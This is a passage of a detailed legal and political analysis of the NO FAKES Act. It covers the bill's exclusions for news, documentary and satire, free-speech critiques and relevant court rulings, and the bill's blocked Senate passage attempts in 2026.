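NetChoice asked the committee to delay the bill until the sponsors had fixed it. It raised objections about over-removal and overlapping state laws, and called the counter-notification system "unworkable" for creators. The notary requirement, which the substitute did not change, gives that last complaint some force.

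Before the vote, ten civil society groups urged the committee not to advance the bill in its current form. They included EFF, the ACLU, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, and the Organization for Transformative Works, which represents fans who make works based on existing stories. They warned of the risk to lawful speech and said that a background actor who signs a release on set could lose control of her face for years. The new signature rule doesn't help her, because she signs the release herself. The groups asked Congress to look first at existing remedies and then write narrower laws for specific harms.

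Mitch Glazier, who heads the record labels' trade association, said the coalition behind the bill included "free speech advocates" and "free market groups". Blackburn's list includes no organization devoted mainly to free speech. Several such organizations signed the letter against the bill, as did the free-market R Street Institute.

Public Knowledge also signed the letter, although S&P Global reports that the group did not oppose the bill but wanted a significant overhaul. These positions are compatible, since the letter objected to the bill in its current form. Lee, Cruz and Schmitt also wanted changes, but they were willing to let the bill leave committee first.

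## Whether the exemptions protect satire, news and documentary

The free-speech concerns that Lee, Cruz and Schmitt raised in June dominated the debate in the months after the vote. They mostly concern one paragraph of the bill, which lists five uses of a digital replica that do not violate the right even if the person depicted objects.

### The five exclusions

| Excluded use | Main conditions | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
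|---|---|---|---|
| News, public affairs and sports | The report is "bona fide", and the replica is its subject or materially relevant to it | A report about a fake video of a senator that shows part of the video | A channel that has a clone of Tom Hanks read the day's news |
| Documentary, history and biography | The replica portrays the person as themselves and doesn't falsely suggest that the person took part | A film about Elvis Presley with a captioned AI re-creation of a private conversation | The same scene without a caption, if viewers take it for real footage |
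| Commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody | The work is "bona fide", and the use is "consistent with the public interest" | A video mocking a mayor's record on potholes | A fake confession whose maker first calls it satire after the victim sues |
| Fleeting or negligible use | None | A face visible for a second in a crowd scene | A supporting role |
| Advertising for any of the above | The replica is relevant to the work advertised | A trailer for the Presley film | A dental plan advertisement |

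The bill does not define "bona fide", which means roughly "genuine", or "the public interest". EFF asked in 2024 whether citizen journalism would count as bona fide news and who would decide whether a replica is materially relevant. A judge would decide both questions if the dispute reached court. The exclusion covers a news "broadcast or account", and the word "account" suggests that a blogger can qualify as well as a television station.

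Relevance is easy to show when a news story is about the replica itself. It is harder to show when a newsroom uses a replica to report something else, for example by having cloned voices read a leaked transcript. The voices are relevant to the story, and the news exclusion has no rule about false impressions, but a broadcaster that hid the cloning would struggle to argue that its report was bona fide.

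The documentary exclusion allows "some degree of fictionalization", so a biographical film can invent dialogue. But if the replica is part of a musical recording that accompanies the film, the exclusion applies only where the First Amendment protects the use. While the right lasts, a studio filming the life of a dead singer could therefore often re-create her speaking voice without asking her heirs, but it would generally need permission to re-create her singing on the soundtrack.

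The advertising exclusion covers advertisements for a "work", such as a film or a news program. A shoe company that parodied a senator in a commercial probably couldn't use this exclusion, because a shoe isn't a work. The company would have to rely directly on the satire exclusion, and the bill is unclear about whether an ordinary advertiser can do that.

None of the five exclusions applies if the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct. The bill borrows its definition of such conduct from federal child pornography law, which includes simulated sex but normally not plain nudity. Someone who makes a sexual fake of a classmate therefore can't claim the exclusion for parody. A newspaper reporting on such a fake could not rely on the news exclusion if it reproduced the explicit part, and crude political satire can lose its protection however obvious the joke is.

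### Why an AI label is no defense

Under the bill, labeling a replica as AI-generated or unauthorized is not a defense. This rule makes sense because deception is only one of the harms the sponsors want to prevent. A fake Drake song competes with the real ones even if its title includes "AI", and a labeled sexual deepfake still humiliates the person in it. Scammers could also put a disclaimer in tiny print, and people often crop labels out when they repost a video.

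But deception is also the best-established reason for restricting this kind of speech. Once a label makes clear that Hanks never said the words, it is harder to justify letting the government stop people from hearing them.

Labels would still matter as evidence. In the rule on coincidental resemblance, the committee wrote that a disclaimer "shall not constitute evidence". The rule on AI labels has no such wording and only prevents a label from being a defense in itself. A filmmaker could therefore point to a caption to show that a scene created no false impression, and a comedian could point to the word "satire" to show her intent. The label would help either of them but would not guarantee a win.

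### Karen Bass as the Joker

The videos that Cruz cited in committee supported Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles. In one of the most popular, Pratt plays Batman and Mayor Karen Bass wears the Joker's white makeup. X users have watched it over 5 million times, according to TIME's *These Strange A.I. Videos Boosted Spencer Pratt's Campaign* (2026). Cruz treated the videos as Pratt's own, but TheWrap's *AI-Generated Spencer Pratt Ad Sees Gavin Newsom Eat Cake* reports that the filmmaker Charles Curran shared this one and that Pratt's campaign says it did not commission it. Pratt reposted it, however, and under the bill it would not matter much whose video it was, because reposting also makes a replica available to the public, and both men presumably knew that Bass had not agreed.

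The video probably contains a digital replica of Bass. The definition depends on how realistic the representation is, so it doesn't matter that nobody believes she put on the makeup and terrorized the city. Curran could argue that a painted comic-book villain isn't highly realistic. That might work for a cartoonish version, but it is risky for a film-like video whose joke depends on everyone recognizing the mayor. The video also depicts Governor Gavin Newsom and former Vice President Kamala Harris, who could each bring a separate claim.

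Curran's real protection is the satire exclusion, and his case for it is very strong because the video ridicules an elected official during an election campaign. Mediaite's *Spencer Pratt's Dem Opponent Claims She's Scared Over 'Violent' Videos* reports that Bass called the videos "scary" and feared that they could "provoke" unstable people. She was not making a legal argument, but a politician in her position could argue that satire which might lead to violence is not "consistent with the public interest". A judge should reject that argument. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish speech as incitement only if the speaker means to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed.

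So Cruz chose one of the safer examples. Curran would probably win in court, although a platform could remove the video long before then.

In another video, four women finish a pilates class and confess to each other that they are voting for Pratt. If AI invented the women, the video contains no digital replica unless one happens to resemble a real person, in which case the coincidence rule would usually protect the maker. A third video shows Pratt as a Jedi fighting Bass as Darth Vader. Pratt evidently liked such portrayals, but a candidate who disliked being shown as a superhero could object. The maker would then have to defend the video as commentary, since a flattering portrayal is not obviously satire of the person it flatters.

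The Miami Herald reported that the videos raised new questions about how California's laws apply to AI-generated political content. The NO FAKES Act would leave state laws on election-related replicas in force, and its satire exclusion applies only to federal claims. A satirist could therefore comply with the federal law and still face a state claim, unless the First Amendment blocked it.

### Satire with no obvious joke

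Cruz raised a harder example when he objected on September 30, asking whether the bill could reach satire from sites like The Onion, according to Raw Story. The Onion's humor often depends on deadpan imitation of news reports. Suppose a similar site posts a 30-second clip of a senator at an ordinary lectern, announcing that he will return his salary until he has read every bill he has voted for. The site's readers get the joke, but then somebody reposts the clip without the site's name and thousands of people believe it.

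The clip is clearly a digital replica. The site's history of satire would help show that the clip is bona fide satire, but the senator would argue that misleading voters is not in the public interest. The bill leaves open whether the audience must recognize the satire, and whether a court should judge the clip as the site published it or as most people saw it.

The site would probably win, because its other articles make its purpose clear. An anonymous account with no history would have a weaker case for posting the same clip.

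The knowledge requirement protects people who share the clip because they believe it, but not the site, which knows that the senator never agreed. Everyone who shares an obvious parody also knows it is fake, and usually knows that the subject didn't authorize it, so they all depend on the satire exclusion.

Senators and their critics already disagree about what counts as satire. According to Inserra, writing for the Cato Institute, Senator Peter Welch argued at the markup that the bill was needed to stop an AI advertisement attacking Representative Becca Balint, because the advertisement "was not satire". Balint is one of the bill's House sponsors. Inserra concludes that people who feel wronged by criticism will argue that it is not legitimate satire or commentary. He is surely right, but a law that accepted every defendant's claim to be making satire would protect nobody.

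Another incident in the Los Angeles race shows why. In October 2026, Nithya Raman's mayoral campaign filed ethics complaints against a super PAC over an AI-generated voice that impersonated her, as Seedorff reports in *Fake AI voice posing as Nithya Raman draws ethics complaints* (2026). The satire exclusion should not protect people who make a recording only to pass it off as a candidate's real voice. But a platform employee who hears only the audio may find it hard to tell such a recording from the senator's announcement, because in both a realistic voice says something the politician never said. They differ in the maker's purpose and the original context, which a takedown notice need not mention.

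### A dead person's voice in a documentary

*Roadrunner*, a 2021 documentary about the chef and television host Anthony Bourdain, includes a few lines in his voice that he wrote but never recorded. The director, Morgan Neville, had the audio generated with AI after Bourdain's death and did not tell viewers which lines were affected. The bill would not apply to the film's original release, because it covers only conduct after enactment, but it could apply to anyone who kept distributing the film after that. A new film could easily use AI in the same way.

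The filmmakers would need permission from whoever held the right, usually the heirs, unless the documentary exclusion applied. They would meet the exclusion's first condition, because the voice represents Bourdain as himself. They would have trouble meeting the false-impression condition, because a viewer who hears him read his own email will naturally assume the recording is real.

The filmmakers could reply that they lose the exclusion only if "the work" falsely appears to be an authentic work in which Bourdain participated, and that a documentary full of genuine footage of him is authentic. This argument is reasonable if "the work" means the whole film, but they would probably lose if the term means the individual recording. A caption reading "voice re-created with AI" would easily avoid the question.

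The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, thinks this condition "swallows the exception" because any realistic re-creation can look authentic. FIRE's *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression* gives the example of a fourth-grade teacher who faces thousands of dollars in damages for showing her class an AI video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy.

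FIRE was writing about the 2025 bill. The 2026 bill would almost certainly protect the teacher, because it exempts accredited nonprofit schools and their employees when they act without any commercial purpose. It also exempts nonprofit libraries and archives that meet certain conditions. Libraries were among the groups that wrote to Coons and Tillis in September 2024 (R Street Institute, *Coalition Letter Outlines Serious Concerns with the NO FAKES Act*, 2024).

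A history enthusiast who earned money from the same Reagan video on YouTube would not qualify for the school exemption. But he could caption the video and rely on the documentary exclusion, which also covers replicas that portray people "in a historical or biographical manner". The condition therefore narrows the exclusion less than FIRE suggests, because it mainly rules out realistic scenes whose artificial origin the filmmaker hides.

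That still restricts filmmakers. Some directors will think a caption ruins a scene, and an estate that dislikes a critical film will have a new way to attack it. Under current law, a dead person's family generally can't sue for defamation on that person's behalf, so filmmakers have a good deal of freedom to portray the dead unflatteringly.

### The critics' case

Inserra's best objection is that the list of exclusions is closed, so any use that isn't on it is a violation, even if it harms nobody. For example, if somebody posted an AI video of Tom Hanks congratulating a local softball team, and labeled it as AI, Hanks could still sue for $5,000, because the video isn't news, documentary, commentary or satire and he is on screen throughout.

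The exemptions don't clearly cover fiction either. In *Forrest Gump* (1994), the filmmakers altered old footage so that President Kennedy appeared to talk to the fictional hero. A new film that did this with AI might qualify as a "historical" portrayal with some fictionalization, or as satire, but its lawyers could not be sure of either. Inserra expects the closed list to make some AI content illegal even though courts have held similar content constitutional.

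FIRE argues that almost all of the replicas the bill covers are fully protected speech, not fraud or defamation, which the government can already punish. Defamation requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, and a public official must also prove that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Under the NO FAKES Act, the mayor or the senator would not have to prove any of this. The defendant would be liable if the replica was unauthorized, the defendant knew it, and no exclusion applied.

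Ordinary speakers may worry more about the cost of proving that an exclusion applies than about its wording. In *The NO FAKES Act Threatens Free Speech Online*, a statement about an earlier version of the bill, Santana Boulton, a legal fellow at the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, says that individual speakers typically can't afford to go to court to prove that one applies. Courts usually expect the person who relies on an exception to prove it, and the bill has no special rule about this. Its rule on legal fees favors plaintiffs, which makes losing expensive for defendants.

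Speakers sued under the NO FAKES Act could also lose the protection of state "anti-SLAPP" laws. These laws, which California and many other states have, let a defendant ask a court to dismiss a weak lawsuit over public speech early and usually recover legal fees. Federal courts generally don't apply them to federal claims, so a satirist who can use California's law against a state right of publicity claim probably could not use it against a claim under the Act.

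TechFreedom also warned that speakers would have no recourse if their speech contained an unauthorized replica but the First Amendment protected it. The committee's text partly addresses this, because an uploader can now cite any "valid legal defense" in a counter-notification. But the sender of a notice only has to believe in good faith that the five listed exclusions don't apply, so Hanks could honestly demand the removal of the softball video even if a court would find that the First Amendment protects it.

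The critics are right that the list is too short and that "consistent with the public interest" is a bad test for satire. Judges should avoid deciding whether a joke about a senator serves the public interest. Congress could delete the phrase and add an exclusion for any other use that the First Amendment protects. Boulton objects that "savings clauses rarely save laws that infringe on the First Amendment". But with the exclusion, a sender would have to consider whether speech outside the five categories is protected before demanding its removal.

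### The supporters' case

The actors' union SAG-AFTRA argues in its petition, *Support the NO FAKES Act*, that deepfakes can ruin anyone's life, whether the victim is a public figure or a high school student, and that people need the power to say "Not my face. Not my voice." On this view the softball video isn't trivial. Hanks may not want to congratulate strangers, and if anyone may publish a realistic copy of him doing so, he has lost control over what he appears to endorse. Actors have another reason to object, since a free replica can replace a paid performance.

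Blackburn denied on the Senate floor that the bill threatens free speech and described it as a tool against online scams that would plainly be illegal offline. Although this is a good argument for a right against fake dental advertisements, it is a poor answer to Cruz, because nobody in the debate defended scams and the bill covers much more than that.

Supporters' better answers come from the bill's text, which expressly lists satire, parody, criticism and news, so a speaker can point to those words instead of relying only on constitutional arguments. The bill doesn't cover cartoons, impressionists or written jokes, so nobody needs permission to mock Bass in a sketch with an actress. Someone who shares a fake by mistake is not liable, and neither is the maker of a general-purpose AI tool for what its users publish. Coons could fairly add that the exclusions have been public since 2023 and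 went through hearings and a markup.

The film industry's support carries some weight because it had strongly objected to earlier drafts on free-speech grounds. Sheffner (2024), testifying for the studios, told senators that states that wrote or amended right-of-publicity statutes in recent decades had routinely exempted expressive works altogether. He warned that without such exemptions, these laws could chill art, humor, political commentary and journalism. The studios endorsed the bill three months later, after the sponsors revised it.

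But the NO FAKES Act covers expressive works and then excludes some of them on conditions, which is not the kind of exemption Sheffner described. The documentary exclusion suits studios well because they make biographical films and employ lawyers who can check the conditions before release. Their approval is therefore weaker evidence that the exclusions would work for a comedian who makes videos on a phone.

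### Performance and imitation in the courts

A speaker who falls outside the exclusions can still argue that the First Amendment protects the speech. As Lisa Ramsey told the Senate in 2024, a restriction on a song, film or political video would probably face strict scrutiny. Supporters would argue that courts should treat the right more like copyright, which restricts speech but rarely faces strict scrutiny.

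Their main precedent is *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). A television station filmed Hugo Zacchini's entire 15-second human cannonball act at an Ohio fair and showed it on the news. The Supreme Court ruled 5 to 4 that the First Amendment did not protect the station from his right-of-publicity claim. The majority reasoned that people who could see the entire act on television would be less willing to pay to see it at the fair, and compared his interest to those that copyright and patent law protect.

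*Zacchini* supports the bill most strongly on AI music, where a convincing clone can take listeners and income from the singer. The comparison still isn't exact, because the station in that case broadcast a real performance and a voice clone creates a new one. The case supports the bill much less when the person imitated is a politician, because a mayor, for example, has no paying audience for her press conferences that a fake one could take away.

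Supporters gained another argument from *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), in which the Supreme Court upheld a rule against registering a trademark that contains a living person's name without that person's consent. The Court relied partly on a long tradition of protecting people's names. But the ruling denied the applicant only the benefits of registering "Trump too small". He could still sell his T-shirts, whereas a satirist could owe damages under the NO FAKES Act.

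State courts have developed a more detailed test, known as the "transformative-use" test. In *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001), the California Supreme Court asked whether an artist had added enough to a celebrity's likeness to make it something new, or had merely copied it. The artist, who sold T-shirts with realistic drawings of the Three Stooges, lost. Two years later, in *Winter v. DC Comics*, the same court protected a comic book that turned two musicians into half-human worms. In *Keller v. Electronic Arts* (2013), a federal appeals court applied the test to a video game with a realistic college quarterback. The game's maker lost because the character played football, the activity the real player was known for.

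Under this test, Bass as the Joker resembles the worms. The deadpan senator is closer to the quarterback because he makes an announcement at a lectern, as senators do, although the words and the joke are new. The bill's focus on "highly realistic" copies helps it under *Keller*, because judges are least likely to find those copies transformative. But the bill's position is weaker without an exclusion for transformative use, because the statute itself doesn't protect transformative work that falls outside the five categories.

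The actress Olivia de Havilland sued the television network FX over a drama series in which another actress played her. The trial judge thought the series could not be transformative because FX had tried to make the portrayal as realistic as possible. A California appeals court reversed that decision in 2018 and held that the First Amendment protects such portrayals whether or not the producers buy the person's rights. The ruling supports the bill's exclusion for biographical works but raises doubts about the conditions attached to that exclusion. A court might treat a copy of de Havilland's own face differently because it is more likely to mislead viewers than an actress playing her.

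*Sarver v. Chartier* (2016) is a more serious problem for the sponsors. An army bomb-disposal expert claimed that *The Hurt Locker* was based on him and sued for violation of his right of publicity. A federal appeals court applied strict scrutiny and rejected the claim. It distinguished *Zacchini* partly because the soldier had not built up a performance or a marketable identity that the filmmakers took. This suggests that the right would be easier to defend in court for Taylor Swift than for an eighth grader or a mayor, even though the bill's main promise is to protect everyone.

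The court's reasoning may not extend to every private victim, since a realistic fake can invade privacy in ways that *The Hurt Locker* did not. But a politician who wants to suppress satire would also have to overcome *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). The Supreme Court unanimously held that a public figure could not recover for emotional distress over a crude parody without proving that it contained a false statement of fact, made knowingly or recklessly. The magazine had published a fake interview in which the preacher Jerry Falwell described having sex with his mother. If a satirist acted out that joke in an explicit AI video, none of the bill's exclusions would apply, so the rule on sexual material is one of the parts of the bill most likely to face a constitutional challenge.

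### Rulings on election deepfakes

Courts have recently considered laws aimed at political fakes. Christopher Kohls, who publishes political parodies online, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". California then passed AB 2839, which restricted deceptive AI content about candidates around elections and exempted satire only if it carried a prominent label. Kohls sued, and federal judge John Mendez blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment.

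His reasoning counts against the NO FAKES Act in two ways. He applied strict scrutiny to AI-generated political speech, and he thought that counterspeech and existing laws, such as defamation, were less restrictive ways to address the harm. Critics say the same about this bill. The NO FAKES Act is also broader than the California law in one respect, because it can apply to a video that fools nobody. The California law covered only content that would look authentic to a reasonable person and that the speaker published knowingly or recklessly.

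Other features of the bill compare well with AB 2839. The California law singled out speech about elections and let anyone who received a deceptive video sue over it. The NO FAKES Act applies to all subjects and gives the claim mainly to the person depicted, as the older right of publicity does. The bill also does not require satirists to label their work. Mendez objected to California's labeling rule because the required text would have filled the screen in Kohls's video.

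Mendez also struck down AB 2655, which made large platforms remove or label election deepfakes, because it conflicted with Section 230. That ruling doesn't threaten the NO FAKES Act, since Congress can make exceptions to Section 230. But both decisions weaken the clause that preserves state laws on election-related replicas, because even if Congress leaves those laws in place, courts can still strike them down under the First Amendment.

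A federal judge in Minnesota took a different approach in January 2025, when Kohls asked her to block that state's law on election deepfakes. She refused, in part because the law covered only fakes that a reasonable person would believe, and nobody would believe videos that he had labeled as parody. The NO FAKES Act has no such limit. If Congress added one for political speech, it would protect both the Joker video and the labeled version of the senator's announcement, and the law could still cover recordings that really do impersonate a candidate.

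A court is unlikely to strike down the whole NO FAKES Act over satire. Under *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), someone who challenges an entire law on free-speech grounds must show that its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, and this bill also covers scam advertisements and fake endorsements. The bill also has a severability clause, so the rest of the law would survive if a court rejected one provision or application. Courts would more likely protect satirists and filmmakers one case at a time. Unlike a film studio, most people who post a parody can't afford to defend such a case.

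## The blocked attempts to pass the bill, July to December 2026

After the committee vote, Blackburn negotiated with the White House over the summer on a larger AI package that would include the NO FAKES Act. When the talks stalled, she asked the Senate to pass the bill on its own by unanimous consent, on September 30 and again on November 17, but Cruz objected both times.

### The package with the White House

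Under the package, the Trump administration would accept the NO FAKES Act, federal age verification and the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) if Congress blocked state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported on June 10 in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*. Blackburn is also a lead sponsor of KOSA. Her version would give online platforms a "duty of care", requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to children.

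The NO FAKES Act's own preemption clause displaces only some state claims over digital replicas. The package would have displaced a wider range of state laws. A June article carried by ArcaMax, a news syndicator, describes "limited subject-area preemption" of some AI and child safety laws, which presumably means that federal law would have displaced state laws only on the subjects it covered.

Raw Story traces Blackburn and Cruz's feud over this issue to 2025, when a proposed five-year ban on state AI regulation collapsed during negotiations over the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending law. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to drop the idea.

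Blackburn needed Cruz because the package was expected to go through the Commerce Committee, which he chairs. He was considering a markup of AI bills on July 29, according to *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026), but the committee had not scheduled one as of July 21. Cruz had told Politico in June that the markup was for legislation with "a real chance of passing into law".

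On July 20, both senators met Trump in the Oval Office, but he did not give the package his final endorsement. Blackburn said afterward that she hoped to get the agreement "across the finish line before the end of the year".

Press reports differed on where Cruz stood. Duball notes that Politico's anonymous sources described him as wary of the package's chances, while Punchbowl News later reported that he would back it. Cruz's own account, in the automated transcript PolitiQuote's *I don't see a path that [No Fakes] actually gets to pass*, suggests that both could be right. He says he told Trump that he had "no problem" with an endorsement but that "the math doesn't work", because the bill would need 60 votes and he did not know of a single Democrat who supported it.

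The website added the words "No Fakes" to that title, and Cruz almost certainly meant the package. Eight Democrats sponsor the NO FAKES Act, so his remark is poor evidence that the bill would fall short of 60 votes on its own.

His arithmetic makes sense for the package, because Republicans held 53 seats and needed at least seven Democrats to end debate. The obstacle was probably preemption, since a Democrat who wanted both KOSA and the NO FAKES Act could still vote against the package to protect her own state's AI laws. KOSA was not the obstacle, as it had 73 cosponsors and the Senate had passed an earlier version in 2024 by 91 votes to 3. Combining the bills also brought together their opponents, including some free-speech groups that opposed the deal for other reasons.

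The House was working on different bills. In June it advanced a package built around KOSA. The package left out the duty of care and lost the Senate's support as a result. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were leading work on a separate framework that would preempt state AI laws. Even if Blackburn had won over the Senate, she would have had to reconcile her package with these House proposals.

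By the end of September the larger deal had stalled, and Raw Story reported that Cruz had failed to help broker it. The White House was by then promoting voluntary measures. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that leading AI executives signed an accord with Trump on September 29 on the safety of the most advanced models. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson appeared with them and promised "steady hands" but no legislation. The next day Blackburn took the NO FAKES Act to the Senate floor as a standalone bill.

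### The first objection, September 30

Blackburn told the Senate that the bill would set "clear guardrails" to protect creators in Tennessee and across the country. Cruz answered that it wasn't ready. He asked whether it could apply to satire or the AI-generated images that Trump regularly shares on social media. That would depend on how courts read the bill's exclusions.

"I am happy to work with you," he told Blackburn. "But at least as of now, I object."

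Coons replied that the bill had been through all the usual legislative steps, including hearings, technical assistance and markups. He called it "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is". Few AI bills had received as much attention, but Cruz objected to the text, and the version on the calendar had not changed since June.

Raw Story says that Cruz "did vote for" the bill in committee, but the voice vote left no record of how he voted. He had little chance of defeating it there anyway, because half the committee sponsored it and he would have needed every other member to vote no with him. On the floor, he could block the bill without any other senator's support.

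He also gave up very little by letting the bill out of committee. He could state his concerns, avoid a fight with 11 colleagues and keep his power to object later. His position was stronger once the bill was on the calendar than in committee, because anyone who wanted to pass it quickly had to satisfy him.

Other AI bills ran into the same problem. Cruz had blocked a different AI safety bill the day before, and Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators stopped attempts to fast-track two such bills in September. Cruz contrasted these proposals with his own TAKE IT DOWN Act, which he described as the only major AI-related bill to become law in the current Congress. That bill had also failed once, when a single senator objected, before it passed.

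### Why the Senate did not hold an ordinary vote

Cruz alone could not have stopped the bill if John Thune, the Republican majority leader, had scheduled an ordinary debate. Thune's most likely reasons for not doing so were a shortage of time and disagreement within his party.

As of July 21, the House and Senate had only 33 shared working days left in the year, by Duball's count. By mid-September, the chance to pass any AI legislation before the midterm elections was essentially gone, according to Everett and Gold's *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus on AI bills that month and described Trump as still opposed to regulation.

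Thune would have had to spend that time on a bill that three Republicans on the Judiciary Committee wanted to change. One of them, Cruz, could have prolonged the debate for as long as the rules allowed. A leader may accept this for a bill his party badly wants, but the NO FAKES Act divided Republicans.

KOSA's history suggests that broad support is not enough to get floor time. It had 73 cosponsors, more than the 60 votes needed to end debate, yet as of June neither a committee nor the full Senate had taken it up in this Congress. The NO FAKES Act had 16 sponsors, so it would have needed 44 more senators to reach 60. It might well have found them, since nobody recorded opposition in committee, but this is uncertain without a floor vote.

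### The second objection, November 17

Blackburn asked for unanimous consent again on November 17, two weeks after winning the election for governor of Tennessee. Cruz objected again, and this time they argued about the negotiations as well as the bill. Blackburn complained that Cruz had taken more than six weeks to propose edits, and that they had arrived only as she reached the floor.

If that is what happened, her complaint is fair regardless of what was in the edits. She could not have agreed to them on the spot without consulting Coons, the House sponsors and groups that had negotiated the text, such as the record labels and YouTube. Cruz also had more than six weeks to prepare. He first raised his concerns in committee on June 18, five months earlier, and did not put an amendment to a vote there.

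There are some mitigating facts. The six weeks included the end of the midterm campaign, when Blackburn herself was running for governor. The bill's sponsors also did not have to wait for Cruz, because they knew which parts of the text worried him and could have drafted changes themselves.

The content of the edits matters more for the bill's future than their timing. If Cruz wanted only to remove the words "consistent with the public interest" from the satire exclusion, the sponsors could probably agree quickly, because victims of scams and sexual fakes would lose almost no protection. If he wanted platforms to review notices before removing anything, he would be reopening the compromise between the labels and YouTube.

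An agreed text could pass very quickly without another markup, because a senator can ask for unanimous consent to adopt an amendment and pass the amended bill in a single request. But Lee, Schmitt and Padilla had also asked for changes in June, and any one of them could object to a text that satisfied only Cruz.

### The defense bill

Supporters of a stalled bill often try to attach it to legislation that Congress has to pass, which at the end of the year is usually the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. Attaching the NO FAKES Act to it would have helped Blackburn, because a senator who dislikes one provision may still vote for the whole bill.

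In 2026, senators used the defense bill for an online safety measure other than the NO FAKES Act. On November 17, the day of Cruz's second objection, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that a package of amendments to the Senate's version included a bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. Their bill would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse. Mollenkamp does not list the NO FAKES Act among the measures in the package.

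Other proposals were also competing for space. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties pushed to add stricter controls on exports of AI chips after a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. Attaching the NO FAKES Act might not have overcome Cruz's opposition, because the leaders who assemble these packages usually avoid provisions that a senior senator of their own party strongly opposes.

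### The House companion

The House Judiciary Committee had not taken up the companion bill, H.R. 8915, by late June, and the House had not passed it by December. Rep. María Elvira Salazar's office welcomed the Senate committee's vote on June 22, but it had no formal effect on the House bill.

Passing the Senate would not have guaranteed a vote in the House. In January 2026 the Senate passed S. 1837, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. It is narrower than the NO FAKES Act and raises fewer questions about satire, but the House still had not taken it up by November 17, when the activist Paris Hilton joined other supporters at a press conference to demand action. If Cruz had not objected to the NO FAKES Act that same day, it too would have been waiting for the House, with less than seven weeks of the session left.

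### The bill's status in December 2026

S. 4591 is still on the Senate calendar, and Free Speech Coalition lists its placement there on June 24 as the latest action. The two failed requests did not change its place on the calendar or its text. Cruz's edits have no formal status unless the Senate adopts them.

The bill expires on January 3 unless Congress passes it and the president signs it first. Cruz could still withdraw his objection, but the House would then have to pass the same text within days. That is possible only if nobody in either chamber puts up much resistance.

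Three of the four senators who have led the bill since 2023 are leaving the Senate. Durbin is leaving too, and *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (McDermott, 2026) lists him among the sponsors.

| Senator | Reason for leaving | Who chooses the successor |
|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn, Republican | Elected governor of Tennessee | The governor of Tennessee |
| Amy Klobuchar, Democrat | Elected governor of Minnesota | The governor of Minnesota |
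| Thom Tillis, Republican | Did not seek reelection | North Carolina's voters, in November |
| Richard Durbin, Democrat | Retiring | Illinois's voters, in November |

Either Blackburn or the outgoing governor, Bill Lee, will appoint her replacement, depending on when she resigns from the Senate (Skinner, 2026, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*). The new senator will serve until the election of November 2028. Lee signed the ELVIS Act, so he, like Blackburn, may well pick someone sympathetic to the NO FAKES Act, but the appointee would not be obliged to sponsor it.

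Coons would be the only one left of the original four. He would lose his main Republican partner, but his party will control the Senate by 56 seats to 44 and the House by at least 259 to 173, according to Lau and colleagues. Senate Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer of New York as their leader on December 1, so he, instead of Thune, will decide which bills reach the floor. Cruz will lose the chairmanship of the Commerce Committee but will still be able to block unanimous consent.

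An ordinary vote might be easier to win. If all 56 Democrats supported a new version, they would need four Republicans to end debate. Eight Republicans sponsored S. 4591, and no more than six of them will remain after Blackburn and Tillis leave. A new version could therefore get the 60 votes it needs if Democrats like Padilla got the changes they wanted and Schumer was willing to spend the time.

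He will have many other uses for it. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, and Democrats have promised investigations into AI companies, chip exports and surveillance. House Democrats have not decided whether to create a special committee on AI, which some of their incoming committee leaders oppose because it could take over part of their committees' work.

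States can keep passing their own laws in the meantime. Duball pointed out in July that Blackburn, as governor, might turn her views on technology into the kind of state laws her package would have restricted.
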